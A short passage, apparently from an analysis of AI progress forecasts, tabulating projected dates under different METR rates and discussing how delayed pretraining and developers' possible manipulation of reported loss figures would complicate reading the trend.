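| 0.156 (METR's rate for 2026) | February 2027 | March 2027 |
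| 0.057 (average since GPT-4o) | June 2027 | October 2027 |
| 0.022 (METR's rate before 2026) | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 |

Reaching 0.68 by March would not prove that AI research caused the faster fall in 2026, because a company can keep building up compute for several months. A return to 0.057 a year by the middle of 2027 would fit the delayed-research account well.

Slower progress at Anthropic would be harder to interpret, because the company has deliberately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Loss may also become a less reliable measure of progress if developers adopt Pachocki's proposal to base common limits on AI development on it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training. If companies had a reason to report higher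 losses, a flatter curve would not necessarily mean that progress had slowed.
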